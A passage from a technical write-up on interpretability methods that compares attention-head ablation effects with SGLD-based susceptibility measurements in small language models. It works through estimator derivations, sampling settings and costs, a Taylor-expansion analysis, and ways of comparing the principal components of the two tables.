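The suppression reading is less secure than the expression reading, as the definition itself shows. Let V be the variance of the overall loss across the draws for one head, and let b be the slope of the token's loss against the overall loss. If the overall loss rises by 0.01 nats, the token's loss rises by 0.01b nats on average. The covariance of the two losses is bV, so the susceptibility is

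χ_xy = −(bV − V) = V(1 − b).

An entry is negative when b is greater than 1 and positive when b is less than 1. In the invented example, b is 8.2 for "heron" and 0.57 for the closing bracket. Damage to head P makes both tokens harder to predict, and the bracket's susceptibility is positive only because the effect on it is smaller than the effect on the average token.

Standardizing the column does not fix this. The overall loss is the average of the token losses, so b averages exactly 1 over the data, and subtracting the column's mean leaves the line between positive and negative entries at b = 1. A head literally suppresses a token, meaning that harming the head helps the token, only if b is negative. It is safer to read a mildly positive entry as below-average dependence on the head. An ablation delta of zero means that removing the head made no difference, whereas a susceptibility of zero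 means that the token responds like the average token. Counting how often the signs match would therefore be misleading, but a correlation down the column does not depend on where zero lies.

The sign can depend on the context as well as on the token. In Hacker News posts, Baker and colleagues found that one induction head in the 3M-parameter model had positive susceptibilities for the slash in web addresses and negative ones for the slash between alternatives, as in "either/or". To test whether the sign reflects a head's direct effect on the logits, they compared each token's average susceptibility with the average direct effect of the head's output weights on that token's logit. The relation was very weak, and its slope was positive for some heads and negative for others. So expression does not imply that a head directly raises the logit of y.

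### Sampling settings

The table gives the settings for the per-token measurements on the 3M-parameter model and three Pythia models. Wang and colleagues reused the 3M model's settings when they tracked it through training.

| Setting | 3M model | Pythia-14M | Pythia-410M and 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampler | SGLD | preconditioned SGLD | preconditioned SGLD |
| Localization γ | 300 | 300 | 300 |
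| Inverse temperature nβ | 30 | 3 | 10 |
| Step size ε | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Batch size | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Chains | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Draws per chain | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Steps between draws | – | 55 | 160 |

A higher γ keeps the samples closer to the trained weights. A higher nβ gives more influence to the shape of the loss, meaning which directions harm the model. A larger step size explores the distribution faster but distorts it more. In the 3M model, the γ term alone removes 15% of a weight's displacement at each step, so the chain crosses the distribution quickly. The step size for Pythia is 100 times smaller, which makes successive states much more alike. This is probably why Gordon and colleagues ran 55 steps between the draws they kept from Pythia-14M.

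The sampler also uses a preconditioner based on RMSProp, a common training method that divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. This shrinks the steps of weights with large gradients relative to those with small ones. The batch size sets how noisy each gradient estimate is, while more chains and more draws reduce the random error in the final covariance.

The value of nβ matters even when it is as low as 3. Gordon and colleagues repeated the Pythia-14M measurement with the same covariance formula but with nβ = 0, which removes the loss from the sampling distribution and leaves Gaussian noise of the same scale around every trained weight. The resulting columns had only a low to moderate correlation with the originals and were more similar across components. The first principal component explained 87% of the variance, compared with 71% for the original matrix. The shape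 of the loss therefore contributes differences between components that the noise alone only partly reproduces.

Gordon and colleagues list 32 components for their 780,000-row Pythia-14M matrix, although the model has only 24 heads. The count fits 24 heads, six feed-forward blocks and the two matrices that encode and decode tokens. The same rule gives their totals for the other five Pythia models, including 410 components for a model with 384 heads. To compare susceptibilities with head ablations, the researcher needs to select the head columns before any step that averages across a row, because the other columns would change the average.

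### A common term in the estimator

The formula that Baker and colleagues used in practice differs from an ordinary covariance in one respect. For draw t with only head j free, let f_t = L_n(w_t) − L_n(w*) be the rise in the overall loss, and let e_t = ℓ_xy(w_t) − L_n(w_t) be the excess loss on the token. An ordinary covariance would subtract mean(f) × mean(e) from mean(f e), with every average taken over the same draws. Their estimator takes the average excess loss from a separate set of draws, w′_t, in which all the weights of the model are free:

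χ̂_xy = −mean(f e) + mean(f) × mean(e′), where e′_t = ℓ_xy(w′_t) − L_n(w′_t).

In the formal definition, the restriction to one head belongs to the observable φ_C, so any average that includes φ_C uses the one-head draws. The average of the excess loss alone does not include φ_C, so it runs over the full posterior. Both terms that contain φ_C also include a constant from the Dirac delta, but this constant is the same for every token in a column, so standardizing the column removes it.

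The following rearrangement does not come from Baker and colleagues or any other published source. Adding and subtracting mean(f) × mean(e) gives

χ̂_xy = −[ mean(f e) − mean(f) mean(e) ] + mean(f) [ mean(e′) − mean(e) ].

The first bracket is the ordinary one-head covariance. In the second, both averages include the token's excess loss at the trained weights, which cancels. For token sequence i and head j, let c_ij be the one-head covariance and m_j the average rise in the overall loss, mean(f). Let s_ij be the average change in the token's excess loss when only head j varies, and s′_i the average change when all the weights vary. The estimate is then

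χ̂_ij = −c_ij + m_j s′_i − m_j s_ij.

The quantity s′_i does not depend on the head, so each column contains the same list of token values s′, multiplied by that head's scale m_j. Each value measures how much more the token's loss rises than the average token's when the whole model is slightly disturbed.

The common term can outweigh the covariance. For head P and "heron", c_ij is 0.002525, m_j is 0.03 and s_ij is 0.20 − 0.03 = 0.17. If disturbing the whole model raises the excess loss on "heron" by 0.50 nats, the estimate is −0.0025 + 0.03 × (0.50 − 0.17), or about +0.0074. This appears to indicate suppression, even though the one-head covariance indicates expression. Subtracting the column's mean would not correct the sign, because the excess losses average to zero over the data.

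If s′ is large compared with the other terms, all the columns will resemble one another, and the first principal component will have nearly equal loadings on every head. Baker and colleagues found this pattern in the 3M model. s′ may therefore contribute to the shared first component, but this has not been demonstrated. The one-head covariances could also be similar across heads, for example if some tokens are easily disrupted whichever head changes.

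The sign of the shared component helps indicate whether it comes from similar covariances or from the common term. Easily disrupted tokens should have negative values in every column if it comes from similar covariances, and positive values if it comes from the common term. In the 3M model, values along the shared component were broadly positive for word endings, repeated pairs and closing brackets, and negative for word starts and spaces. Word endings and repeated pairs are often easy to predict, so a disturbance can raise their loss a lot. Their positive values therefore fit the common term explanation, but only if disturbing the whole model raises their loss more than average.

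A direct test, which needs no new sampling, is to compute X twice from the same one-head draws, once with mean(e′) and once with mean(e), and compare the variance explained by the first component. Correlating the component's scores with s′ would provide further evidence. Later analyses subtract each row's mean over heads to remove the shared component, but this cancels the common term completely only if the term has the same size in every standardized column.

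Gordon and colleagues refer readers to the 2025 paper's appendices for the implementation, so their Pythia matrices may contain the same term. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues use an ordinary covariance from a single set of draws, which doesn't contain this term. They don't need a second set because their observables are losses on benchmark data and aren't restricted to one head.

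### Cost and sampling quality

The susceptibility matrix takes far more compute than the ablation matrix. For the 24 heads of Pythia-14M, the ablation matrix takes 25 forward passes per passage. With 4 chains of 100 draws, the susceptibility matrix takes 9,600 passes for the heads and 400 for the draws with all weights free, which is 400 times as many in total. Sampling also takes about 550,000 gradient steps, because it runs 25 sets of four chains with 55 steps between draws.

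Baker and colleagues estimate that the cost of one checkpoint grows in proportion to

m × s × (T + kF),

where m is the number of components, s the number of draws, T the cost of a training step, k the number of datasets and F the cost of a forward pass. They report spending about $2,000 on all 384 heads of Pythia-410M and about $5,000 on those of Pythia-1.4B, for a single checkpoint each. This works out at roughly $5 and $13 per head. The per-token measurements on the 3M model, which included several training runs and more than a dozen datasets, took 16 A100 graphics processors 50 hours each.

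Gordon and colleagues used 16 H200 processors for Pythia-14M and 40 for each of the two largest models, and every run finished within five days. Baker and colleagues think the method is feasible for models of 10 billion parameters. They say the main obstacle to scaling is that each component needs separate samples, and suggest that measuring only some of the heads could reduce the computation.

They regard sampling quality as the method's main limitation. The effect of the SGLD settings on susceptibility estimates remains poorly understood, and successive draws are correlated, so 100 draws contain less information than 100 independent ones would. Averaging over several chains only partly solves the problem. The theory also assumes that w* is a local minimum of the loss, but ordinary training may not reach one exactly.

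Sampling may also become harder as models grow. Gordon and colleagues found fewer clusters of tokens in the larger Pythia models than in Pythia-14M, and list the difficulty of sampling more weights as one possible cause. A weak correlation between X and the ablation matrix could therefore come from poor sampling or from a real difference between the measurements. Rerunning the chains with new random seeds would show how much of X is noise, but would not reveal an error that every chain shares, such as one caused by too large a step. Detecting such an error requires varying γ, nβ and the step size and checking whether the tokens in each column stay in the same order.

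## How the two measurements are related mathematically

Ablating a head and adding noise to its weights both move those weights away from their trained values by some displacement θ, so the loss on each token can be written as a function of θ. An ablation delta is the change in the loss at one distant point, while a susceptibility is a covariance over many points scattered around θ = 0. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by its slope and curvature at a point, shows which features of the function affect each measurement.

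### Ablation as a single large displacement

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) notes that a layer's output matrix divides into one block per head. Zeroing a head's block removes that head's output on every text, as zero ablation does. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) ablate heads in Pythia-1B this way and compare the effects with the shape of the loss around the trained weights.

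Zero ablation is therefore a fixed displacement d of the weights. Its entries are the negatives of the trained weights in the head's output matrix and zero in the head's other three matrices. In Pythia-14M, it changes 4,096 of the head's 16,384 weights. A partial displacement td multiplies the head's output by 1 − t, so the points on the straight line from the trained weights to the ablated weights correspond to every degree of partial ablation.

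Mean ablation also adds a constant vector to the residual stream. The layer's output bias could supply that vector, but all the heads in the layer share this bias, so mean ablation is not a displacement of one head's weights alone.

An ablation delta depends only on what the head writes, whereas a susceptibility also depends on how the weights produce it. For example, if a head's value weights are doubled and its output weights are halved, the head writes the same vectors, so every ablation delta stays the same. But fixed-size noise in the weights now disturbs those vectors differently, so the susceptibilities can change.

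The scale of the noise also matters in practice. Ji and colleagues measured how strongly random changes to the weights of each of Pythia-1B's 144 heads and feed-forward blocks affect the model's predictions, first with equal noise on every weight and then with noise scaled to the typical weight size in each matrix. The two rankings of components by effect had a rank correlation of 0.72 on generated bracket strings and 0.56 on natural text, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

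### Slope and curvature in an ablation delta

For one token sequence, let g be the gradient of the per-token loss with respect to the head's weights, and let K be the matrix of its second derivatives, both at the trained weights. Near θ = 0,

ℓ(θ) ≈ ℓ(0) + g·θ + ½ θᵀKθ.

Setting θ = d gives the ablation delta:

a ≈ g·d + ½ dᵀKd.

The slope term g·d, which can be positive or negative, describes how the loss begins to change as the head's output shrinks. The curvature term describes how that change speeds up or slows down. Because d removes the whole output block, higher-order terms can also be large.

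There is some evidence that the slope can account for most of an ablation's effect. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) reports an experiment on eight chains of mathematical reasoning in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The experiment shrank the residual stream at one position and layer by a chosen fraction and measured how much the log probability of the answer fell. For the positions and layers with the largest effects, the median fall was within about 10% of the linear prediction. However, the experiment altered positions in the residual stream, not heads, and errors in individual cases could be much larger.

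To do the same check for a head, a researcher runs the model on the texts with the head's output scaled to 95% and again with it scaled to 105%. Each token's slope term is its loss at 95% minus its loss at 105%, with the difference divided by 0.10. For 160 passages and the 24 heads of Pythia-14M, this takes only 7,680 forward passes. Subtracting the slope term from the delta leaves the curvature and higher-order terms, which the researcher can compare with the susceptibilities separately.

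If the trained weights are a minimum of the overall loss, the token gradients average to zero. To second order, the mean of a head's ablation column is then ½ dᵀHd, where H is the curvature matrix of the overall loss. So the slopes can determine which tokens have large deltas without affecting the column's mean.

### Curvature in a susceptibility

The following formula is derived from Baker and colleagues' definition and is not one of their reported results. It assumes that the trained weights are a minimum of the overall loss, all the losses are quadratic nearby, and the sampled displacements are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix S.

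Under these assumptions, a displacement θ raises the overall loss by

f(θ) = ½ θᵀHθ.

It changes the token's excess loss by

e(θ) = g·θ + ½ θᵀDθ, where D = K − H.

The susceptibility is −Cov(f, e). The displacements θ and −θ are equally likely and raise the overall loss by the same amount, but they change g·θ by opposite amounts. The covariance of f with g·θ is therefore zero. For the remaining term, the standard formula for Gaussian variables is Cov(θᵀHθ, θᵀDθ) = 2 tr(HSDS), where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Multiplying by the two factors of ½ and the minus sign gives

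χ = −½ tr(HSDS).

The token's gradient no longer appears in the expression. If the samples spread equally in all directions with standard deviation σ, the expression becomes −½σ⁴ tr(HD). This sums the token's excess curvature over all directions, giving more weight to directions in which the overall loss curves more sharply. The curvature term in an ablation delta measures curvature only along the direction d.

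The gradient disappears only because the overall loss is flat at its minimum. Individual token losses usually have nonzero gradients at the trained weights, so the covariance between two of them does depend on gradients. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) studies covariances with the loss on a training example. For models whose loss curves upwards in every direction, the leading term of this covariance is the classical influence function, which estimates how extra weight on that example would change the trained model.

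Without the gradient, susceptibilities to this order differ between possible next tokens after the same context only because the logits respond non-linearly to the head's weights. The loss is log Z − z_y, where only the logit z_y depends on which token y came next. If the logits changed linearly with the weights, z_y would affect the slope of the loss but not its curvature, so every possible next token would have the same susceptibility. One source of non-linearity is that the head multiplies its value weights by its output weights.

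### One weight and two tokens

For example, a head might have a single weight, with an overall curvature of 2, an ablation that moves the weight by −1, and sampled displacements with a standard deviation σ of 0.1. The susceptibility formula for one weight is −½HDσ⁴, and σ⁴ is 0.0001.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient g | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Curvature K | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Excess curvature D | −2 | +2 | 0 |
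| Slope term of the delta | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Curvature term of the delta | 0 | +2 | +1 |
| Ablation delta | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Susceptibility | +0.0002 | −0.0002 | 0 |

The two tokens could make up the whole dataset, because their gradients average to zero and their curvatures average to 2. Ablating the head harms both predictions equally, but on the usual reading of the signs, the head suppresses token 1 and expresses token 2.

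The disagreement can also go the other way. A third token with gradient +3 and curvature 4 would have an ablation delta of −3 + 2 = −1, so ablation would improve its prediction. Its susceptibility would be −0.0002, the same as token 2's.

Suppose the gradient g and curvature K vary independently across many tokens. The ablation delta is −g + ½K, and the susceptibility with its sign reversed is proportional to K minus a constant. If g and K have equal standard deviations, the two measurements correlate at 0.45. If the standard deviation of g is five times that of K, the correlation falls to 0.10. The low correlation that Baker and colleagues found in the 3M-parameter model could therefore follow from the definitions alone, even with perfect sampling.

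### How the gradient can return

If training stopped short of a minimum, the overall loss has a gradient ḡ at the trained weights. With samples still centred there, the formula becomes

χ = −ḡᵀS(g − ḡ) − ½ tr(HSDS).

The new term can be important even when ḡ is small, because it shrinks with σ² while the curvature term shrinks with σ⁴. Suppose the two tokens in the example are part of a larger dataset with an overall gradient of +0.02. The new term is then about +0.0002 for token 1 and −0.0002 for token 2, which doubles both susceptibilities. A gradient of −0.02 would almost cancel them. Incomplete training can therefore strengthen or weaken the relation with ablation, depending on the sign of the overall gradient.

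A sampler that follows the loss drifts downhill if it starts from weights that are not at a minimum. Ji and colleagues show that the average change in the loss can then be negative. A negative average for a head, beyond sampling error, therefore means that the head's weights were not at a minimum. Ji and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing the loss on text with the KL divergence from the trained model's predictions, which is zero at the trained weights and cannot be lower anywhere else.

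Asymmetry in the overall loss has a similar effect, even at an exact minimum. In the one-weight case, if the overall loss has third derivative T, the susceptibility gains a term −½Tgσ⁴. This term has the same power of σ as the curvature term, so using smaller displacements does not shrink it relative to the curvature term. The gradient drops out completely only if the overall loss rises equally on both sides of the trained weights.

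The gradient also adds random error when the number of draws is finite, because displacements in opposite directions don't balance exactly. With 400 independent draws, the error for token 1 has a standard deviation of about 0.00016, nearly as large as the true susceptibility of 0.0002. Smaller displacements make the problem worse, because the error scales as σ³ and the susceptibility as σ⁴. Ji and colleagues evaluated every random direction with both signs, which cancels this kind of error, but a Langevin chain doesn't produce such pairs.

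All the tokens share the same draws, so each token's error is its gradient multiplied by the same random vector. Across tokens, these errors can therefore correlate with the slope term of the ablation deltas, and the sign of the correlation can change from run to run.

### The patching identity

Ji and colleagues prove an identity that connects ablation and weight noise, although the two interventions look quite different. Suppose a weight displacement θ changes a head's output on some text. Adding that change to the head's output in the original network, without altering any weights, gives exactly the same predictions as displacing the weights. This holds for displacements of any size.

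The identity holds only if the patch uses the output change for the same text and includes it at every position. The head's weights must also affect the rest of the network only through the head's output, and all other weights must stay fixed. The proof follows the computation forward through the network. The patched head has the same output as in the displaced network, so each later part receives the same inputs and computes the same result.

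Ji and colleagues checked this for one head and one feed-forward block in Pythia-1B. For each, they used eight sampled sets of weights and tested on both bracket strings and natural text. Patching reproduced every log probability exactly for the feed-forward block and to within about 0.00002 for the head, a difference they attribute to rounding.

Zero ablation is the case θ = d, where the patch subtracts the head's whole output. So patching experiments could produce every ablation delta and every loss that enters a susceptibility. The matrices still differ, because a column of A records the change in loss from a single patch per text, while a column of X uses hundreds of random patches per text and records a covariance with the overall loss.

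In a related first-order result, a small patch and a small weight change have the same initial effect if one direction in weight space produces the patch on every text. Ji and colleagues warn that zero ablation and mean replacement may not meet these conditions. Zeroing a head's output corresponds to one direction in weight space, d, but it makes the full change d rather than a small step along it, so the first-order effect g·d is only part of the delta.

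Ji and colleagues give a reason to expect the two measures to agree about whole heads. If later layers depend strongly on a head's output, then both scaling that output and perturbing the weights that produce it should change the predictions more. They call the measures "distinct contractions of a shared behavioral metric", meaning that one takes the curvature along a single direction and the other combines it over many. This argument concerns the size of a head's overall effect, not the order of the tokens within its column. In X, that size appears in the scale of the raw column, so standardizing the columns removes it.

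The tables can also agree because both fail to detect heads that can replace each other. Ji and colleagues give the function a + b − ab, with a and b both trained to 1. Its value stays at 1 if only one input changes, but falls to 0 if both become 0. If a and b represented two heads, ablating or adding noise to just one would have no effect, so both tables would contain zeros for these heads.

### The Gaussian baseline

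The formula −½ tr(HSDS) also depends on S, which the sampler determines. For a quadratic loss, samples from the localized posterior have variance 1/(nβκ + γ) in a direction with curvature κ, so they spread less in directions where the overall loss curves more sharply. Setting nβ = 0 makes the variance 1/γ in every direction.

With the Pythia-14M settings of nβ = 3 and γ = 300, including the loss in the sampler multiplies a direction's contribution to the susceptibility by 1/(1 + κ/100)², where κ is the direction's curvature. This factor is 0.98 for κ = 1, 0.83 for κ = 10, and 0.25 for κ = 100. If the quadratic approximation holds, the samplers with and without the loss should therefore give clearly different tables only when some directions have curvatures in the tens or higher.

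Gordon and colleagues made this comparison on the same 780,000 token sequences. Their interpretation of susceptibilities assumes that the shape of the loss contains information about a network's internal structure. If plain Gaussian noise had given similar results, the loss would have added little to the sampling.

The Gaussian table had a low to moderate correlation with the original table and a larger first component. It also gave fewer clusters, 288 instead of 510. Its clusters were smaller, with a mean of 567 sequences against 976, and contained less varied tokens, with a mean entropy of 0.94 against 1.23.

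The Gaussian clusters also reflected fewer distinctions between tokens. In the original table, opening and closing quotation marks formed separate clusters, as did the symbols that begin opening and closing HTML tags. In the Gaussian table, opening and closing quotation marks were not separated, and there was a cluster for the symbols that begin closing tags but none for those that begin opening tags. Gordon and colleagues conclude that the Gaussian version is "in many ways inferior", although they acknowledge having no clear measure of cluster quality.

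Extra sampling noise in the original table could have lowered the correlations between its columns, but it probably didn't produce larger clusters or finer distinctions. The size of the displacements is a more serious alternative explanation. Without the loss term, weights move farther in steep directions, so the Gaussian samples probably damage the model more. Severe damage might affect the same vulnerable tokens regardless of which head changes, making the columns more alike. A researcher could test this by increasing γ in the Gaussian version until both samplers raise the overall loss by the same amount on average.

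The difference between the tables also suggests that the displacements were not very small. The loss term multiplies the probability of each displacement by exp(−3f), where f is the rise in the overall loss. If f varied by only 0.03 nats, this factor would vary by about 9%, and the two samplers would give similar results. A substantial difference probably requires rises of several tenths of a nat in at least some heads. By comparison, Ji and colleagues accept a displacement as local only if it changes the loss by at most 0.1 nats and stays within limits on other changes in the predictions.

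The quadratic approximation is accurate for small enough displacements. When Ji and colleagues moved each weight in Pythia-1B by about 2.5% of the typical size in its matrix, the median error in the approximated average divergence was 0.04%. But under standard SGLD settings, the weights moved by several times their typical size and the predictions changed. If the Pythia-14M samples moved similarly far, −½ tr(HSDS) would still explain why the matrices need not agree, but it could not reliably predict individual susceptibilities.

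Varying γ would test whether the formula applies. When γ is large enough to dominate the loss term, doubling it halves the variance of every weight. The raw one-head covariance should then fall to a quarter of its value if the curvature term dominates, or to half if a leftover gradient dominates. If the ratio differs from both by more than sampling error, that would suggest a mixture of the two or displacements too large for the expansion.

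## Comparing principal components

Ablation deltas and susceptibilities can disagree in individual cells but still show similar patterns across heads or tokens. Principal components make these patterns easier to compare by summarizing them as loadings over heads and scores over tokens. Baker and colleagues computed principal components for their susceptibilities but not for their ablation deltas, so they don't report how well the two align. The calculation is easy once both tables exist, but the result depends heavily on how the researcher prepares them.

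### Preparing the tables

Both tables need the same token sequences as rows and the same heads as columns, in the same order. The mix of tokens also matters, because frequent tokens contribute most of the variance. In a sample of about 163,000 tokens of GitHub code, Baker and colleagues counted about 43,000 single spaces. A component of a table built from that sample might mostly separate spaces from other tokens.

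The researcher then limits the extreme values, standardizes the columns and centres the rows, in that order.

Extreme values are mainly a problem for ablation deltas. In the earlier example of a heavy-tailed column, 1% of the entries, at 2 nats each, accounted for about 94% of the sum of squares. Clipping replaces every value beyond a limit with the limit itself, and a limit of 0.25 nats reduces this share to about 20%. A rank transform reduces it to about 7% by replacing each value with its rank in the column, usually converted to the matching quantile of a normal distribution. The rank transform discards the sizes of the deltas and spreads out the near-zero entries, whose order may be mostly noise. Clipping keeps more information, but the limit is arbitrary, so it is worth trying several.

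Standardizing the columns converts each entry to a value z_ij. In an ablation table, this removes the head's average importance and the overall size of its effects. Standardized tables therefore cannot show whether the heads that matter most under ablation also respond most strongly to small weight changes. That comparison requires the raw means and standard deviations.

Row centring subtracts the token's average over all H heads:

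r_ij = z_ij − (1/H) Σ_k z_ik.

For example, a row with entries 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 1.2 has a mean of 1.8, so centring changes it to 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and −0.6. This removes the large response common to all four heads and leaves the differences between them. Row centring does not rescale the rows, so tokens that the model predicts with near certainty still have small deltas. Dividing each row by its norm would correct this, but it would also magnify the noise in rows where no head has much effect.

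### The shared first component

For the 3M-parameter model, Baker and colleagues used a separate table for each of the two layers, standardized by column but not centred by row. The first component was nearly uniform in both layers and explained 95.34% of the variance in layer 0 and 99.14% in layer 1. The next two components explained only 1.83% and 0.73% in layer 0, and 0.39% and 0.11% in layer 1. If all pairs of heads within a layer were equally correlated, the first component's shares would imply correlations of about 0.95 in layer 0 and 0.99 in layer 1.

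Wang and colleagues describe tokens as spread along this component by their average susceptibility across heads. It therefore measures how the heads as a group respond to a token. Baker and colleagues found a similar component when they analysed the heads' responses to whole datasets at 29 points in training. It again loaded on all the heads, and it explained 85.78% of the variance.

The ablation table may have a shared component too, for instance because some tokens are easy to disrupt whichever head is removed. By a theorem of Perron, if every pair of columns is positively correlated, the first component's loadings all have the same sign. Two such components look aligned even when their loadings are unrelated. If the loadings are independent draws, uniform between 0 and 1, the cosine between the two vectors is close to

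(½ × ½) / (⅓) = 0.75,

where ½ is the average loading and ⅓ is the average squared loading. Loadings that vary less give an even higher cosine. If they vary independently by about 10% around their mean, it is about 0.99. A cosine of 0.99 between the two first components could therefore mean only that each table has a response common to all heads.

Row centring removes the uniform direction. Every row then sums to zero, so the loadings of every remaining component also sum to zero. Both tables need centring. If the researcher centres only the susceptibilities, the susceptibility components will have a cosine of zero with any uniform component of the ablation table, regardless of the individual heads' effects.

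Comparisons of attention patterns have a similar problem. In trained transformers, most of a head's attention often goes to one "sink" token, usually the first in the text. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?*, compared heads in ten pretrained models with and without the sink. Removing the sink reversed 17% to 47% of the judgments about which of two heads was more similar.

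A shared trend can also inflate correlations over the course of training. Ji and colleagues tested whether a component of Pythia-1B became more sensitive to weight changes when the effect of ablating it grew. Changes in these two quantities between neighbouring checkpoints had a median partial rank correlation of 0.51, but this mostly reflected a trend across the whole model.

Gordon and colleagues describe centring the rows of their Pythia tables as equivalent to removing the first principal component. This is exactly true only if the component's loadings are equal. If its loading vector has cosine c with the uniform direction, row centring leaves a fraction 1 − c² of its variance, or about 2% at c = 0.99. In layer 0 of the 3M model, that remainder would be 1.9% of the table's original variance, slightly more than the whole second component. In layer 1, it would be about five times the second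 component. The researcher should check whether the leading component of the centred table is just a remnant of the original first component by correlating its scores with the row means from before centring.

The shared response is still worth comparing, but separately from the differences between heads. Correlating the row means of the two tables shows whether tokens that are generally sensitive to ablation are also generally sensitive to small weight changes.

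Analysing the layers together can also change the result. When Wang and colleagues put all 16 heads of the 3M model in one table, the second component had mostly positive loadings in layer 0 and mostly negative ones in layer 1. When they analysed each layer separately, the second component contrasted heads within that layer. Ablation deltas may also differ between layers, since only heads in earlier layers can act through later heads. The pooled susceptibility and ablation tables could therefore have similar components because both differ between layers, even if their patterns within each layer are different. Centring the rows within each layer removes the difference between layers.

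### Alignment over heads and over tokens

In the formulas below, A and X are the prepared tables, with the sign of X reversed so that positive entries indicate helpful heads in both. Let v_A and v_X be the loading vectors of one component from each table, both of length 1. The alignment over heads is the absolute cosine

|v_A · v_X|,

and the alignment over tokens is the correlation between the scores,

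corr(A v_A, X v_X).

These can give opposite answers. The next table shows invented ablation effects for four heads, P, Q, R and S, and two possible sets of susceptibilities. Each cell lists the values for the four heads in order.

| Token | A | X, version 1 | X, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated word in code | +1, +1, −1, −1 | +1, +1, −1, −1 | +1, −1, +1, −1 |
| Repeated word in prose | +1, +1, −1, −1 | −1, −1, +1, +1 | +1, −1, +1, −1 |
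| New word in code | −1, −1, +1, +1 | +1, +1, −1, −1 | −1, +1, −1, +1 |
| New word in prose | −1, −1, +1, +1 | −1, −1, +1, +1 | −1, +1, −1, +1 |

Each table has a single component. In both version 1 and the ablation table, the loadings of heads P and Q have the opposite sign to those of R and S, so the cosine between the two sets of loadings is 1. But the scores have a correlation of 0, because the ablation table separates repeated words from new ones and version 1 separates code from prose. Version 2 separates repeated words from new ones, as the ablation table does, so the score correlation is 1. However, it groups P with R instead of Q, so the cosine is 0.

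The correlation over all 16 cells is 0 for both versions. When each table has only one component, the cell correlation is the product of the cosine between the loadings and the correlation between the scores. Moderately good alignment of both the loadings and the scores therefore gives a fairly weak match between cells. If both values are 0.7, the cell correlation is 0.49.

The RV coefficient compares whole tables without selecting components:

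RV(A, X) = ‖AᵀX‖² / ( ‖AᵀA‖ ‖XᵀX‖ ),

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. It ranges from 0 to 1. When the columns have mean zero, as they do here, it is identical to linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure of similarity between neural network representations. The calculation needs only H × H matrices, so a table with hundreds of thousands of rows is no obstacle.

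The RV coefficient measures whether the two tables place the same tokens close together. Shuffling the head columns of X would not change it, so it cannot show that the same heads are responsible. In the invented example, the coefficient is 0 for version 1 and 1 for version 2. To compare the heads, the researcher can calculate the correlation between every pair of heads in each table, then correlate the two lists of correlations. Eight heads give 28 pairs, and the 24 heads of Pythia-14M give 276.

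In terms of principal components, the RV coefficient is

RV = Σ_i Σ_j λ_i μ_j ρ_ij² / √( Σ_i λ_i² × Σ_j μ_j² ),

where λ_i and μ_j are the components' shares of variance in A and X, and ρ_ij is the correlation between their scores. Multiplying the shares gives large components most of the weight. If both tables had the variance shares of layer 0 in the 3M model, the RV coefficient without row centring would be within about 0.1 of the squared correlation between the two first components' scores. It would reveal almost nothing about the differences between heads.

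### Signs, swaps and subspaces

A component's sign is arbitrary. Taking absolute values of both alignments removes this ambiguity but can hide disagreement between the tables. If every entry of X were the opposite of the matching entry in A, both absolute values would be 1. The researcher should instead choose the signs so that v_A · v_X is positive, and then keep the sign of the score correlation. A negative correlation then indicates that the same heads vary together but respond to the tokens in opposite ways. If the cosine is close to zero, there is no reliable way to match the signs.

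Components can also change order. Suppose a contrast between heads P and Q explains 10% of the variance in A, and a contrast between R and S explains 9%. If the shares are reversed in X, comparing components by rank gives cosines of zero, even though both tables contain the same two patterns.

Close variances also make the loadings themselves unstable. If an error ε appears in the covariance between two components with variances λ₁ and λ₂, both directions rotate within their plane by an angle θ, where

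tan 2θ = 2ε / (λ₁ − λ₂).

In layer 0 of the 3M model, the second and third components differ by 1.10 percentage points of variance. An error of 0.1 points would rotate them by about 5 degrees. If they differed by only 0.1 points, the same error would rotate them by 32 degrees.

Comparing subspaces avoids both problems, because a swap or rotation within a plane leaves the plane unchanged. Let V_A and V_X be matrices whose columns are the first k loading vectors of each table. The singular values of V_AᵀV_X are the cosines of the principal angles,

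cos θ₁ ≥ cos θ₂ ≥ … ≥ cos θ_k.

The angle θ₁ is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions at right angles to those already matched. If all the angles are zero, the subspaces are identical. The average of cos²θ summarizes the overlap in one number. The same calculation gives the alignment over tokens when applied to the token scores, with each component's vector of scores scaled to length 1.

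Principal angles treat the k components equally, however little variance they explain, so they can reveal agreement on small components that the RV coefficient would miss. They can also give too much weight to noise. Larger subspaces also overlap more by chance, particularly when there are few heads. In a layer with eight heads, for example, row centring leaves only seven dimensions. Any two four-dimensional subspaces of that space share at least one line, so the smallest angle between them is always zero.

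### Choosing and testing the components

A common way to choose k is to shuffle each column separately and keep only the components that explain more variance than their counterparts in the shuffled table. In a large table with eight standardized columns, each component of the shuffled table explains about 12.5% of the variance. This rule would reject the second component in layer 0 of the 3M model, which explains only 1.83%. Yet Baker and colleagues found this component's contrast between the induction circuit and the other heads in all four training runs. The rule fails because the shared component explains almost all the variance. The second component explains about 39% of the remaining variance in layer 0 and 45% in layer 1.

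A component's share of the overall variance can also understate its importance for particular tokens. Wang and colleagues found that the second component's share of the variance among repeated-pair tokens rose from 2.3% to 6.4% between training steps 9,000 and 17,500, while the induction circuit was forming.

Reproducibility is a better criterion than a fixed share of variance for choosing k, the number of leading components to compare. The researcher splits the documents into two halves, prepares each half separately, and calculates the principal angles between the two sets of k leading components. A suitable k is the largest for which the cosines of all these angles stay above a chosen threshold, such as 0.9, in both the ablation table and the susceptibility table. The researcher should fix k before comparing the two tables, then report whether nearby values give similar results.

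The data should be split by document, not by token, since a random split would put closely related tokens in both halves. Even weak dependence between tokens can make estimates much less precise. If the scores of any two tokens from the same passage have a correlation of 0.01, a table of 163,680 rows from 160 passages estimates an average score about as precisely as 14,600 independent rows would.

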